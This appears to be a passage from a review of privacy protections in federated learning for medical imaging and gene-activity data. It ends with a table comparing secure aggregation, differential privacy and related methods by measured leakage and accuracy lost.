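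Hard labels still reveal something about each hospital as a whole. The server could count how often a hospital's model predicts "tuberculosis" on a balanced set of images, much as Shi, Ouyang and Wang did with probabilities. Secure aggregation could prevent this, because a majority vote needs only the total votes for each class. The main obstacle is that the hospitals need public, unlabelled images that resemble their own. A collection of adult chest X-rays might be of little use to a children's hospital, for example. Kamp lists the method's sensitivity to this resemblance as an open question.

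Public data can help in other ways, as pretraining did for the chest X-rays and as extra samples did in *FPLIER*. Ziller and colleagues are more sceptical, noting that ordinary photographs are a poor starting point for medical models and that pretraining on medical images puts the patients in those images at risk instead. The second objection is weaker when the images are already public, because an attacker could download them.

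The table below compares the protections by message. Losses are in percentage points unless stated otherwise, and an empty cell means the study did not measure that quantity.

| Message and data | Protection | Leakage measured | Accuracy lost | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model updates, brain scans | Secure aggregation | Membership AUC 0.23–0.56 (0.92–0.99 without it) | None noticeable | Raggio and colleagues |
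| Model updates, COVID-19 X-rays | Noise set per image, ε = 1 | Average SSIM 0.06 | | Zheng and colleagues |
| Model updates, COVID-19 X-rays | Noise set per image, ε = 10 | Average SSIM 0.47 | | Zheng and colleagues |
| Gradients, skin lesions | DP, ε = 8 | No images reconstructed | 14.2 (MCC) | Ziller and colleagues |
| Gradients, skin lesions | DP, ε = 1 billion | No images reconstructed | None | Ziller and colleagues |
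| Trained model, chest X-rays | DP, ε = 7.89 per image | | 2.4 (AUC) | Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues |
| Principal vectors, gene activity | Secure aggregation, modelled | Membership AUC 0.61 (0.91 without it) | None | Faes and colleagues |
| Principal vectors, gene activity | DP per donor | | Gene programme not recovered | Faes and colleagues |
| Sum of covariance-like matrices, gene activity | Secure aggregation and public samples | Membership AUC near 1 below one sample per gene, near 0.5 above | | Malpetti and colleagues |
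| Finished models, medical images | A single round | | Up to 53, compared with 100 rounds | Kang and colleagues |
| Flow model and classifier, medical images | Features instead of images | Distance of 0.26–0.77 from the originals | 15.5, none and 3.4, compared with pooled data | Ma, Zhang and colleagues |
| Hard labels, pneumonia X-rays and brain MRI | No weights or probabilities sent | Membership attack close to guessing | Little or none, compared with FedAvg | Lamarr Institute |
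| Transformed records, handwritten digits | Secret dimension reduction | About 23% of images rebuilt to within 10% if the secret leaks | 0.8, compared with pooled data | Imakura and colleagues |
| Transformed records with labels, non-medical tables | Secret dimension reduction | | | Sugawara and colleagues |
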